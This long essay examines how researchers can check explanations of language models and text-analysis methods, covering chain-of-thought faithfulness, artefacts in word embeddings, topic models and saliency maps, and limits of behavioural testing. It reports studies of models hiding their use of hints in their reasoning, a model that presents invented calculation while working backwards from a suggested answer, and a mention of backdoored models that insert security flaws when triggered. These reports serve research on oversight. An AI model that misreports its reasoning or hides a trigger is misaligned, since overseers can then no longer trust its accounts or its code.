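Asking a chatbot how it reached an answer is much easier than tracing the features inside the model that produced it. The chatbot's explanation is also an output, so if such explanations reliably described the process, nobody would need to examine the model's internals.

Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59, then asked how it had arrived at its answer, 95. The model described the method taught in schools, which is to add 6 and 9, carry the 1 and then add the tens. Its internal features suggested that it had instead used two parallel routes. One estimated the total as somewhere near 92, and the other determined that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 must end in 5. Combining the two gave 95. The researchers suggest that the model learned to add and learned to explain addition in separate ways. Its training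 texts contain many explanations of carrying, but these need not match the method the network learned for adding.

The model wrote this explanation after it had answered. A chain of thought, the intermediate text that a reasoning model writes before answering, might be more closely connected to the result. Researchers call it faithful if it reflects what led to the answer. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested two models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), and Young used a similar design on 12 openly available models in *Lie to Me* (2026).

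Young gave each model 498 multiple-choice questions. He then asked every question again with a hint that favoured a wrong answer. One hint attributed the answer to a Stanford professor, for example, and another to the model itself in an earlier conversation. If the model switched to the hinted answer, Young counted it as influenced and checked whether its chain of thought acknowledged the hint.

Young reports that Chen and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged using hints in 25% of the relevant cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. When further training taught models to exploit hints more often, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. Young's own rates range from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and the number of weights a model uses made little difference. For DeepSeek-R1 he found 74.8%, nearly twice the earlier figure. As possible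 explanations, he suggests more explicit hints, changes to the model since the first study and a broader standard for acknowledgement.

The standard used to judge the reasoning matters a great deal. Young mainly used another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, to judge whether the reasoning depended on the hint. His alternative method searched for telltale phrases, accepted any match, and sent the remaining cases to three other models.

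| Hint | Acknowledged, main judge | Acknowledged, alternative method |
|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor favours this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Hidden data contain this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The grading system expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained this answer without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The two methods' results differ most for the hint that gives a professor's opinion, probably because many chains of thought mention the opinion but then present the answer as the result of independent reasoning. Whether this counts as faithful depends on the definition. Some switches to the hinted answer may have been coincidences, because Young asked each question only once without a hint. In those cases, leaving out the hint would not make the chain of thought unfaithful.

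By a rougher count of keywords, 87.5% of the chains of thought mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. Young interprets this as models suppressing what they recognise internally. A simpler possibility is that answers to multiple-choice questions are often too short to mention the hint. Either way, a user who sees only the answer misses information that the chain of thought contains.

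All 12 models date from early 2026 or before, so these rates are weak evidence about the leading models of late 2026. The newer model did better than the older one by 15 percentage points in the DeepSeek family and 12 in the Qwen family. This is encouraging, but two pairs are too few to establish a trend, and the newer Qwen model still failed to acknowledge the hint in almost a third of cases.

### Exposing a false explanation from outside

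Young's results are a good reason to distrust what models write about themselves, but he obtained them by changing the input and comparing the outputs, without looking inside any model. Similar tests can expose misleading explanations even when nobody has planted a hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looks for inconsistent answers to ordinary questions. Suppose a researcher asks a model whether Donne was born before Milton and, separately, whether Milton was born before Donne. If the model answers yes both times and supports each answer with a different argument, the arguments probably did not determine the answers. On such tests, reasoning models are generally more faithful than other models, but not completely faithful.

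Another approach, which Young attributes to Lanham and colleagues, is to cut the chain of thought short or insert a mistake into it, then let the model continue. If the answer stays the same, the model was probably not relying on that part of the text.

Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a problem that required it to multiply the cosine of 23423 by 5, and told it that a person had worked out the answer as 4. The model cannot calculate such a cosine directly, but its chain of thought gave the value as 0.8, as if it had done so. A trace of the model's internal computation showed that it had worked backwards, dividing the suggested 4 by 5. The value 0.8 happens to be correct to one decimal place if the angle is in radians, so someone who checked only that number might have found nothing wrong.

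The researchers then changed the suggested answer, and each time the model produced a chain of thought that ended at the new suggestion. On an easier problem that required the square root of 64, the model reached the correct result whatever they suggested. A tester without access to the model's internals could have run both comparisons and found that the reasoning on the cosine problem followed the hint. The internal analysis added an account of how this happened, but it couldn't explain why the model used the hint.

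*Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) reports an objection by Parcalabescu and Frank, who argue that tests of faithfulness measure whether a model's outputs are consistent, not how it works internally. This matters more when a model passes than when it fails. If its answers follow a hint while its explanation describes a calculation, the mismatch shows that the explanation is unfaithful, but even when the explanation fits all the answers, the model may have produced them in a way the explanation doesn't describe.

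The explanation of 36 + 59 is a case of this kind, because both the school method and the parallel routes give 95. Even a mistake might not distinguish them, since forgetting to carry the 1 gives 85, but so does a low estimate combined with the correct last digit. A tester would need to compare many mistakes. If the model carried digits, answers that are wrong by 10 should occur mostly in sums that require a carry, whereas poor estimates could also cause such errors in sums like 32 + 47, which need no carry. A tester could learn a lot from this comparison if the model often gets short sums wrong, but hardly anything if it always gets them right.

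Young cites Baker and colleagues, who argue that a chain of thought can help people monitor a model even when it isn't completely faithful to the model's computation. A reliable warning may be enough for someone watching for signs that a model is about to do something dangerous, but a researcher who wants to know how the model adds needs more.

### How the network came to be

Naomi Saphra, a machine-learning researcher, argues that researchers can be misled even if they examine every part of a finished network. Her essay *Interpretability Creationism* (2023) compares studying only the final weights to studying animals while ignoring evolution. Training, like evolution, may leave behind structures that were useful only at an earlier stage, so researchers can't assume that a trained network needs every structure they find in it.

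Image classifiers often contain units that respond mainly to one category of image, such as dogs. Earlier experiments had shown that researchers could remove these units without harming performance, which suggested that a network does not need its dog units to recognise dogs. In 2023, a group led by Omkar Ranadive found that the units appear very early in training and then become less common. The network learned badly when the group suppressed them early on, but suppressing them later made little difference, so the units in the finished network were largely left over from early training.

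Saphra's comparison with biology also suggests a reply to the argument for studying training. William Harvey argued in 1628 that the heart pumps blood around the body, more than two centuries before Darwin published his theory of evolution. Researchers can likewise find out what part of a network does by altering it, without knowing how it developed. They had already discovered that the dog units were unnecessary by removing them from trained networks, and the training history explained why the units were there. The comparison therefore supports studying training as well as the finished network, as Saphra recommends, but it doesn't show that every explanation requires studying training.

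Following Saphra's advice also requires copies of the model saved at different points in training, and most companies don't release them. Scholars who use models in their own research may need less information. Simons, Zichert and Wüthrich (2025), in *Large Language Models for History, Philosophy, and Sociology of Science*, urge them to consider how a model was trained and what assumptions it encodes. A model trained mainly on recent text may misrepresent older concepts, so a historian who uses one to trace the meaning of "energy" through nineteenth-century journals may read modern meanings into them. To anticipate this, she needs to know roughly when the training texts were written, but not how the network represents the word.

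## Patterns that come from the model rather than the material

A historian can train a separate word-embedding model on each decade of nineteenth-century journals to avoid reading modern meanings into them. If "energy" then has different neighbours in different decades, the difference seems to come from the journals. But a method can also add patterns of its own, as Syuzhet's filter did when it made every plot end where it began. Readers could safely ignore how a model works if they could always recognise such artefacts in its outputs. Several well-known errors suggest that they often can't, but also that finding an artefact rarely requires a full account of the model.

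### The laws of semantic change

Some words keep their meaning for centuries, while others change within a few decades. "Broadcast", for example, still referred to scattering seeds in the early twentieth century. In *Diachronic Word Embeddings Reveal Statistical Laws of Semantic Change*, Hamilton, Leskovec and Jurafsky (2016) looked for general rules about which words change fastest. They trained a separate embedding for each decade of six collections of English, French, German and Chinese texts. An embedding gives each word a vector, a list of numbers that specifies its position. They rotated each decade's vectors to line up with the next decade's, then measured how far each word had moved using cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors. It is 0 when the vectors point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles.

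The method performed well on changes that linguists already knew about. In the largest English collection, word2vec, the type of embedding that Hamilton and colleagues preferred, got the direction of all 28 known shifts right. It also ranked words by how much they had changed between the 1900s and the 1990s, and Hamilton and colleagues judged that seven of the top ten had really changed meaning. One of the other three was "romance", which apparently made the top ten only because some scanned novels had advertisements on their covers.

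They then proposed two laws. According to the law of conformity, common words change more slowly than rare ones. According to the law of innovation, words with many meanings change faster than equally common words with few. One formula covers both:

Δ(*w*) ∝ *f*(*w*)ᵃ × *d*(*w*)ᵇ

Here Δ(*w*) is the rate at which the word *w* changes, *f*(*w*) is its frequency, and *d*(*w*) is an estimate of how many meanings it has, based on the variety of contexts it appears in. Across the collections, *a* ranged from −1.24 to −0.30 and *b* from 0.08 to 0.53.

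### A century without change

Dubossarsky, Grossman and Weinshall (2017), in *Outta Control*, argued that a real law of meaning change should weaken or disappear in texts where no word changes its meaning. To build such texts, they took 10 million five-word sequences from each year of twentieth-century English fiction in Google Books, grouped them by decade, and shuffled them so that every "decade" contained the same mixture of the whole century. A word could not change its meaning between the shuffled decades, but its vectors still moved, and the vectors of rare words still moved further. The correlation between a word's frequency and its apparent change was −0.748 in the real decades and −0.747 in the shuffled ones.

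They also calculated how much of the variation in apparent change they could explain from a word's frequency and number of meanings. They did this for two ways of representing words. PPMI scores each pair of words by how much more often they occur together than chance would predict. SVD compresses each word's thousands of PPMI scores into 300 numbers.

| Representation and explanation | Variation explained, real decades | Variation explained, shuffled decades |
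|---|---|---|
| PPMI and SVD, frequency | 67% | 56% |
| PPMI and SVD, frequency and number of meanings | 68% | 60% |
| PPMI only, frequency | 8% | 0% |
| PPMI only, frequency and number of meanings | 9% | 4% |

With SVD, frequency explained almost as much in the shuffled texts as in the real ones, so most of the law of conformity was an artefact. In the real texts, the number of meanings added only one percentage point to what frequency already explained. Dubossarsky and colleagues concluded that frequency probably affects semantic change, but only slightly. They also tested a law that Dubossarsky and Grossman had proposed with other colleagues in 2015, that words typical of their category, as "robin" is of birds, change less. This effect was also much smaller than first reported.

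Sampling noise makes rare words appear to change far more than common ones, even if neither has changed. Suppose a word is always equally likely to occur near "sea" and near "land". If it appears ten times per decade, it might occur near "sea" seven times in one decade and four times in the next, by chance. The cosine distance between the counts (7, 3) and (4, 6) is 0.16. If it appears 10,000 times per decade, typical counts might be (5,050, 4,950) and (4,970, 5,030), and the distance between them is only about 0.0001.

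Dubossarsky and colleagues prove this more generally. Suppose *x* and *y* are vectors of length 1 that represent the same word in two independent samples. Their squared distance is 2 − 2*x*·*y*, which is twice their cosine distance. On average, it is also twice the sum of the variances of the vector's entries. The average cosine distance therefore equals the sum of the variances, so any sampling noise produces some apparent change. Dubossarsky and colleagues also show that, for vectors of raw counts, the average distance falls as a word becomes more frequent.

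To find out which step of the method was responsible, they drew 30 samples from the fiction of a single year, 1999, and measured the correlation between frequency and apparent change after each step. The correlation was −0.915 for raw counts, −0.295 for PPMI and −0.793 after SVD. PPMI removed most of the dependence on frequency, and SVD brought it back because the compression distorted the vectors of rare words more than those of common ones.

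Hamilton and colleagues knew that SVD would make common words look more stable, and they chose word2vec for their laws because they thought it avoided the problem. They started each decade's training from the previous decade's vectors so that a word's vector would not move without some evidence. Dubossarsky and colleagues used SVD in their main tests and mention only briefly that word2vec gave similar results, so their evidence against the original procedure is weaker than the percentages suggest.

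Sampling noise can also look like a broader law. *Words are Malleable* (2017) reports that rarer words differed more between Labour and Conservative politicians in the British Parliament under Margaret Thatcher. *Diachronic word embeddings and semantic shifts* (2018), a survey, presents this as a sign that the law of conformity holds between groups as well as periods, though it describes the debate about the laws as still open. But noise would also make rare words differ more between the parties. A researcher could estimate its effect by comparing two random halves of one party's speeches. *Word Embeddings* (2020) uses a similar control to test the law, comparing change in a real historical collection with the variation in a randomly composed one.

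### How historians check embeddings now

Historians now often use models that give each occurrence of a word its own vector, so "virtual" can have quite different vectors in "virtual particle" and "virtual meeting". These models handle words with several meanings better, but they come already trained on large amounts of other text, which is another possible source of artefacts. Zichert and Simons (2026), in *Computational conceptual history of scientific concepts*, consider these models more opaque than most earlier methods. They expect researchers to keep relying on triangulation, comparing the results of several quantitative methods and reading the passages.

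One way to check a model is to use a word whose meanings are already known. Simons chose "Planck", which can refer to a physicist, a constant or a space telescope. He tested how well a model's vectors separated these senses, then used the vectors to trace changes between 1990 and 2022. Zichert and colleagues studied "virtual" in physics texts from 1924 to 2022. They checked their interpretation of the vectors against the nouns that the word most often described, which they found with a program that analyses grammar.

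Numbers from these models still need interpretation. Ahmadi, whose work Zichert and Simons also review, found that a term's vectors vary less in astrophysics articles than in sociology articles. This might mean astrophysicists use their terms more consistently, but differences in topic, grammar or genre could also make vectors vary.

Triangulation works best when the methods are unlikely to share an artefact. Counting the nouns that "virtual" describes doesn't involve vectors, so if the counts and the vectors change in the same decade, the change is probably not an artefact of the vectors. The shuffling test is easier to run with the newer models, because a researcher who uses one model for all periods can shuffle the passages' dates without retraining.

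### Topics that combine unrelated subjects

Errors in a topic model can be harder to notice because readers are good at inventing connections between words. Schmidt's *Words Alone* (2013) tests topic modelling on data that can be drawn on a map, using records of about 11,000 voyages from nineteenth-century American ships' logs. Each voyage served as a text and each day's latitude and longitude as a word, so a ship docked in Boston for two days produced the same word twice.

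With 25 topics, the model separated several of the main whaling grounds, but with nine, one topic combined whaling from Hawaii with the shipping route between the eastern United States and England. Scholars usually label a topic by its most frequent words. Seven of this topic's ten most frequent places belonged to the Atlantic route and none was in the whaling grounds, so Schmidt might have labelled it "transatlantic shipping". He saw the mistake when he plotted every point. He adds that a scholar who noticed both trades in one topic might have made up a story to connect them.

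Schmidt found this artefact by analysing only the model's output, but he had to look at the whole output and know something about shipping. There is no equivalent map for words, so he checked textual topics by dividing them by date.

He trained a model with 125 topics on about 3,500 articles from *PMLA*, a journal of literary studies, and split each topic's words into an earlier and a later half. The most common words in one topic were "grant", "state", "twain", "language", "foreign", "bs" and "teachers", which suggests education in the United States. Before 1959, the topic seemed to be about universities, with "bs" and "ba", presumably the degrees, ranked third and fourth. After 1959, those words fell to 115th and 570th, and the topic was mostly about Mark Twain. The connection between universities and Twain may have been partly accidental, because the program ignored capital letters and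 so could not distinguish the "grant" in "land-grant" from Ulysses Grant, whose autobiography Twain helped to publish.

This was one of the worst topics, and Schmidt had used default settings and done little to prepare the texts. A graph of its frequency would have appeared to show one subject rising and falling. But he knew to look for such cases because he understood that standard topic models assume a topic's vocabulary stays the same over time, and he later recommended this kind of understanding to other scholars.

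Underwood describes another artefact. Some ways of measuring distance in a topic model make change look slower near the beginning and end of the period than in the middle, even if the collection contains the same amount of text from every decade. A literary historian could easily mistake the apparently faster change in the middle for a real upheaval. *Topic models do not model topics* argues that critics have mostly discussed practical problems, such as mixed topics, and have left deeper conceptual ones largely unaddressed.

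### Analogies that could not repeat a word

Arithmetic on word vectors can complete analogies. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a point near "queen". Researchers have used the same arithmetic to look for prejudice in word vectors. *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (2016), by Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues, takes its title from one result, and gives the pairing of man with doctor and woman with nurse as an example of a stereotype.

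However, the usual search program could not have given the unprejudiced answer, that man is to doctor as woman is to doctor, whatever the embedding contained. Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019), in *Fair is Better than Sensational*, point out that the program never returns any of the three words in the question. This rule makes sense for "king" and "queen", where all four words should differ, but for "doctor" it excludes what is arguably the right answer.

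Nissim and colleagues removed the rule and repeated the searches on an embedding trained on Google News. For "man is to computer programmer as woman is to", the answer changed from "homemaker" to "computer programmer". For "he is to doctor as she is to", it changed from "nurse" to "doctor".

The rule had also made embeddings look better at analogies than they were. Without it, accuracy on a standard test fell from 74% to 21%, mostly because the program returned the second word, as in "man is to king as woman is to king". The vectors for "man" and "woman" are fairly close together, so subtracting the first from "king" and adding the second gives a result still close to "king".

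Embeddings may still be biased, and Nissim and colleagues cite other evidence that they are. A different formula, by Bolukbasi and colleagues, still returned "nurse" for "she" after Nissim and colleagues relaxed its restrictions. But its answer to "man is to doctor as woman is to" could be "nurse", "midwife", "gynecologist", "doctors" or "woman", depending on the vocabulary size and on how similar the paired words had to be.

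Selective reporting adds another distortion. Nissim and colleagues describe a case in which researchers accidentally reversed their question and still found an answer that fitted the prejudice they expected. The researchers reported that black is to criminal as caucasian is to police, but the program had paired caucasian with criminal and black with police. They corrected the mistake and later published different examples. When Nissim and colleagues tried to reproduce these, one of the reported answers ranked 7,172nd on average in the program's list.

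A reader with thousands of completed analogies might have noticed that the answer never repeated a word from the question, but could not have told from the analogies alone whether this came from the embedding or from the search program. Nissim and colleagues could tell because they changed the code around the embedding, and they didn't have to explain how the embedding had acquired its vectors.

### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

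Methods for explaining a network can also produce outputs that contain artefacts. Here the network is the material under study. A saliency map, for example, is meant to mark the parts of an image that mattered most to a classifier's decision. A map that highlights the bird in a photograph looks like a good explanation.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested several methods of making these maps by replacing a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, starting at the output end. This destroys what the network has learned, so a map that explains the network should change. The maps from two of the methods, guided backpropagation and guided GradCAM, hardly changed. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, which finds outlines in an image without using a trained network.

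Simple gradient maps, which measure how much a small change to each pixel would affect the classifier's scores, did change. In the maps from two other methods, the bird was still recognisable after Adebayo and colleagues had randomised several blocks of layers, but the maps no longer matched the originals in which pixels counted for the classification and which counted against it. One of these methods multiplies each pixel's value by the network's sensitivity to that pixel. A black pixel has a value of 0 and so scores 0 in any network, which means the shape of a white digit on a black background survives whatever the weights are.

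In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on images with shuffled labels. The networks memorised more than 95% of the training labels but did no better than chance on new images. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of the digit in images of handwritten numbers. Adebayo and colleagues compare this to an explanation of diagnoses from medical scans that stays the same when someone reassigns the diagnoses at random. Such an explanation can't be about the relationship between the scans and the correct diagnoses.

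A control can also mislead if it doesn't suit the task. When an image contains only one object, a trained network and a random one may both produce maps that highlight it. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports tests on images with more than one object, such as a digit and a shape, where only one object determined the label. Guided backpropagation passed these tests, because its maps highlighted the right object and looked different from those of a random network. The method's failure in 2018 therefore depended partly on the images.

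Researchers now apply the 2018 test to their own new methods. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports that randomising the weights of a new image classifier greatly changed its saliency maps, and concludes that the maps show which parts of the image the model uses. That conclusion is too strong, because the test shows only that the maps depend on the weights. A map could depend on the weights and still highlight parts of the image that the model doesn't use.

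Sparse autoencoders raise a similar problem for language models. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that represents a model's intermediate values as a combination of features, only a few of which are active at once. To judge the features, researchers often have a language model describe what each one responds to, and test whether the description predicts when the feature is active. In 2025, Thomas Heap and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on language models with random weights, and found that the features scored about as well as those from trained models. A random network still gives different words different values, so a feature can respond reliably to the word "light" even though the network has learned nothing.

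A high score of this kind therefore doesn't show that a feature matters to the model's behaviour. Lindsey and colleagues' interventions on Claude 3.5 Haiku are better evidence. They changed the model's answer from Austin to Sacramento, and a random network could not have produced the original, correct answer.

But some causal methods can also produce plausible explanations of random networks, according to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025). The title refers to neuroscientists who showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. Their analysis found apparent activity in the fish's brain because it tested thousands of small regions separately and a few passed by chance. The article recommends treating an explanation as a statistical estimate with a stated uncertainty, and testing it against explicit alternatives.

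Some images from interpretability research are hard to check because it isn't clear what they should resemble. In feature visualisation, a program adjusts an image until it activates a chosen part of a network as strongly as possible. The result isn't a picture from the training data or a diagram of the network. Researchers usually add constraints to stop it from looking like noise, so some of what a viewer sees comes from the constraints.

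Offert (2018) argues in *Images of Image Machines. Visual Interpretability in Computer Vision for Art* that feature visualisations can be useful in digital art history if scholars take their "peculiar representational status" into account, and that these images deserve more attention in their own right. An art historian can describe the style of a feature visualisation by looking at it. Before she attributes the style to what the network learned, she should compare the image with others made from a random network or with different constraints.

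### How investigators found the errors

All these cases are evidence against judging a pattern by whether it looks plausible, but they give much less support to the view that investigators must reconstruct a model's mechanism. Schmidt found the combined shipping topic by mapping a complete output, and Dubossarsky and colleagues found the problem with the laws of semantic change by running the same method on shuffled texts. Adebayo and colleagues and Heap and colleagues needed access to the networks, but they tested the explanations without working out what any trained network was doing.

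The control with shuffled texts revealed a problem with the law of conformity, but Dubossarsky and colleagues had to compare the steps of the method to learn that leaving out SVD would remove most of the artefact.

The known errors may also be unrepresentative. Shuffled data and random networks catch artefacts that appear even when there is nothing to find, so those are the ones researchers know about. Other artefacts arise from what a network has learned, and a random network won't reproduce them. For example, a program that dates poems by their old spelling would easily pass a comparison with a random network, because a random network can't date poems at all.

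How we interpret a control also depends on what it changes. Shuffling the decades removed every difference between them, including any change in the kinds of books Google had scanned. Hamilton and colleagues acknowledge such changes in the Google Books data. The small part of the law of conformity that remained after the control might therefore reflect changes in the collection rather than in the language.

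### Link uncertainty

Emily Sullivan argues in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2022) that link uncertainty, a lack of evidence connecting a model to the phenomenon it models, limits what people can learn about the world from the model more than opacity does. She compares a neural network that identifies skin cancer from photographs with one that predicts sexual orientation from pictures of faces. Doctors already have a lot of evidence linking a mole's appearance to cancer, so the first network can add to their understanding. The second network's developers took its results as support for a theory that hormones before birth influence both faces and sexual orientation, but the network may have relied on grooming or on how people choose to present themselves in photographs. Both networks are opaque, so opacity cannot explain why one is more informative than the other.

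The research on laws of semantic change supports Sullivan's argument. Anyone can inspect every step of SVD, yet the method still made sampling noise look like a historical law. Researchers lacked evidence that a larger cosine distance meant a larger change of meaning. Testing the method on shuffled texts provided evidence about that link without making the method more transparent.

Opacity and link uncertainty sometimes overlap, though. For example, the weights of Dobson's ballad classifier revealed that it relied on "pdf", which was also evidence about the link between its labels and real ballads. Inspecting a model is therefore one way to reduce link uncertainty. The two problems are even closer for a saliency map, because the phenomenon being studied is the network itself. A comparison with a random network can show that a map has no connection to what the network learned. But researchers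 need evidence about what the network uses to establish that the map is right, and opacity makes that evidence hard to get.

Some doubts about the link concern the researcher's concepts, and neither a control nor an inspection of the model can settle them. Stine and Deitrick argue that only someone with a theory of the subject can see a mismatch between a cultural question and a model. When Hamilton and colleagues used SVD, for example, "male" was among the ten English words that had moved furthest over the twentieth century. They judged that its meaning had stayed the same, but that its use in discussions of gender equality was relatively new. The word's contexts had changed, so a comparison with shuffled texts would not expose an error. Whether this counts as semantic change depends on whether a word's meaning includes the subjects people use it to discuss.

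## Identical outputs from different processes

Controls such as shuffled texts and random networks expose artefacts because a genuine pattern should change when the data or the weights change. They do not help with underdetermination, where two different processes return the same outputs. How serious this is depends on why the outputs agree. The investigator may have collected too few outputs or missed an input on which the processes differ, or, in the worst case, the processes may return the same output for every input.

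### What 300 harmless replies establish

Suppose an investigator reads 300 independent replies from a chatbot and finds no insults. If the chatbot insulted people in 1% of its replies, she would still have a 4.9% chance of seeing none, which is 0.99 multiplied by itself 300 times. She can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%, but she can't say that it is zero. For *n* outputs without the behaviour, the highest rate *p* that she can't rule out satisfies

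(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

For large *n*, the solution is close to 3/*n*. A service that sends a million replies a day could therefore pass her test even if nearly 10,000 of those replies were insulting. To bring the limit down to one in a million, she would need about three million replies. A single good answer is compatible with a failure rate of up to 95%, so Offert and Dhaliwal's warning about single failures also applies to single successes.

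Finding rare failures this way takes many tests. The long carries that the small addition network gets wrong occur in about one in 22,000 random sums, so a tester would need to try about 66,000 sums for a 95% chance of finding one.

The calculation also assumes that later requests resemble the ones she sampled. Three hundred replies about recipes are weak evidence of how the chatbot responds to a user who insults it first. And if the software always picks the most probable token, sending the same request 300 times gives her only one observation.

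### Why no finite test identifies an unknown machine

In 1956 Edward F. Moore proved that a similar problem affects machines that involve no chance. He studied finite state machines, which have a fixed number of internal states. When someone presses a button, the machine moves to a new state that depends only on the button and the old state. *Bell's Theorem from Moore's Theorem* (Fields, 2012) quotes his result: for any machine and any experiment on it, there are other machines that would have given the same results, though some further experiment would tell them apart.

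A lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare gives the example of a light with two buttons. After an hour of pressing them in various orders, a student finds that button 0 turns the light off and button 1 turns it on. The obvious explanation is a machine with two states, "off" and "on". If she never pressed 1 more than 19 times in a row, her results also fit a machine with extra states that count the presses and keep the light on for good after twenty in a row. She can test for this second machine by pressing 1 twenty times and then pressing 0, but that test wouldn't detect a machine that counts to 21.

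If the student knows that the light has only two states, however, she can identify it in four presses. Starting with the light off, she presses 0 and it stays off, presses 1 and it comes on, presses 1 again and it stays on, then presses 0 and it goes off. She has now tried both buttons in both states, so she can predict how the light will respond to any further presses.

Larger limits also work in principle. Suppose the machine has at most *n* states and she can restart it at will. Any two such machines that behave differently must differ on some sequence of no more than 2*n* − 2 presses, so she can try every sequence of that length. That means 262,144 sequences of 18 presses for a limit of 10 states, and about 4 × 10⁵⁹ sequences for a limit of 100. Cleverer methods need far fewer, but if the machine works like a combination lock that opens only after one particular sequence of 99 presses,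 she may still have to try about 6 × 10²⁹ sequences.

Pressing buttons can't establish the limit on the number of states because, as Fields explains, observations can show that a system has at least a certain number of states, but not that it has no others. Someone who opens the box and finds one switch and no other memory knows the limit, even if she can't explain how the circuit works. *A Remark on Determining the Number of States of a Sequential Machine* (Harrison, 1967) offers a way to find the limit from outside, but only by changing what counts as an external measurement.

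A language model that accepts a limited amount of text has a finite number of possible inputs, so in theory somebody could test it on all of them. In practice there are far too many, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰ inputs of just ten tokens. In 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. A tester who never mentioned 2024 would have seen only secure code.

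Moore's theorem is a weak objection to studying outputs, because it applies to every science that relies on a finite number of observations. Fields stresses that researchers can still propose the simplest machine that fits their results and design new tests for it, but they can't conclude that their description is complete.

### A machine that looks up its replies

Some untried experiment would distinguish Moore's machines, but in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that no conversation of the permitted length could expose as unintelligent. He was arguing against the view that intelligence is simply the capacity to respond sensibly to whatever anyone says. Turing's imitation game encourages this view because the interrogator judges only the replies.

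Block imagines programmers listing every conversation that two parties could type in an hour in which one party's contributions are all sensible. The programmers might base those contributions on what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. A machine stores the list. When an interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and returns its second sentence. When the interrogator types another, the machine finds the conversations that begin with all three sentences, and so on.

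The machine can hold a sensible conversation on any subject for an hour, but Block concludes that it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of the pun. Block compares the machine to a man who plays chess against two grandmasters and copies each one's moves against the other. Anyone watching only one board would think he was a brilliant player. On Block's account, whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on what produced it.

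Ned Block doesn't require intelligent beings to think as humans do. If Martians talked, traded and wrote journal articles like people but processed information very differently, he would call it chauvinism to deny that they were intelligent. His argument only rules out intelligence in systems that use certain processes, such as looking up a stored reply.

One objection is that nobody could build the machine. Block supposes that there are 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of 20 words and that an hour's conversation contains about 100 of them, so the list would have 10¹⁵⁰⁰ entries, far more than the number of particles in the universe. He replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a claim about what the word "intelligence" means, and one conceivable counterexample is enough to refute a definition.

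Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, calculates how long a machine that looks up its replies in a stored table could last in a spoken conversation. He estimates that English speech carries about 17 bits of information per second, so a table covering *t* seconds needs about 2¹⁷ᵗ entries. Even if the machine filled the universe and stored one bit in each of the smallest volumes that physicists consider meaningful, it would run out of storage after about 37 seconds. Allowing for the time signals take to cross the machine reduces this to 27 seconds. A universe ten times older would add only 0.6 seconds to the 37-second limit, because each extra second of conversation multiplies the size of the table by about 100,000. A machine with a radius of one mile and a more realistic storage density would last less than six seconds.

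Block and Shieber can both be right. Sensible conversation doesn't logically imply intelligence, but given the laws of physics, it is excellent evidence that the speaker isn't using a complete table. Shieber similarly concludes that a test of behaviour can reveal the extra conditions that Block's argument requires.

By the same calculation, a model with 70 billion weights, stored at 16 bits each, has room for a table covering about 2.4 seconds of conversation. Its size is therefore enough to rule out Block's machine, without any examination of its internals. However, the calculation excludes only a table that covers everything. Block also suggests a hybrid with a small table and some conversational tricks, and a language model can memorise some passages and handle others by more general means. The model's size is not enough to determine whether a particular answer was memorised or produced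 by more general means, such as "Austin" when the model is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas.

### Two ways to add on a clock face

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found that small networks can give the same answers in apparently different ways. They trained the networks on modular addition, in which counting restarts from zero at a fixed number. Hours on a clock restart at 12, so three hours after ten o'clock is one o'clock, and 10 + 3 = 1. The networks added with 59 in place of 12.

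"The Clock and the Pizza" describes two main algorithms that neural networks learn for modular addition, both of which begin by placing the numbers evenly around a circle. With twelve numbers, neighbours are 30 degrees apart, so 10 is at 300 degrees and 3 is at 90 degrees. The Clock algorithm, which Neel Nanda and colleagues had found in an earlier network, adds the two angles. The total is 390 degrees, a full turn plus 30 degrees, which is the position of 1.

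The Pizza algorithm instead finds the point halfway between the two numbers. For 10 and 3, this point is at 15 degrees, about a quarter of the way from the circle's centre to its edge. The midpoints of 0 and 1, of 5 and 8, and of every other pair that adds up to 1 lie on the same straight line through the centre. Each possible answer has a different line, so the network only has to find the line closest to the midpoint.

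The algorithms differ in how strongly they favour the right answer. Before the network picks an answer, it gives every candidate a score, called a logit. For the numbers *a* and *b* and a candidate answer *c*, with *w* as the angle between neighbouring numbers, the scores are:

Clock: cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

Pizza: |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| × cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

When *c* is the right answer, the part that the two formulas share equals 1. The Clock score is then always 1, but the Pizza score depends on how far apart the two numbers are.

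| Sum, counting in twelves | Clock score for the answer 1 | Pizza score for the answer 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 + 1 | 1 | 0.97 |
| 5 + 8 | 1 | 0.71 |
| 10 + 3 | 1 | 0.26 |

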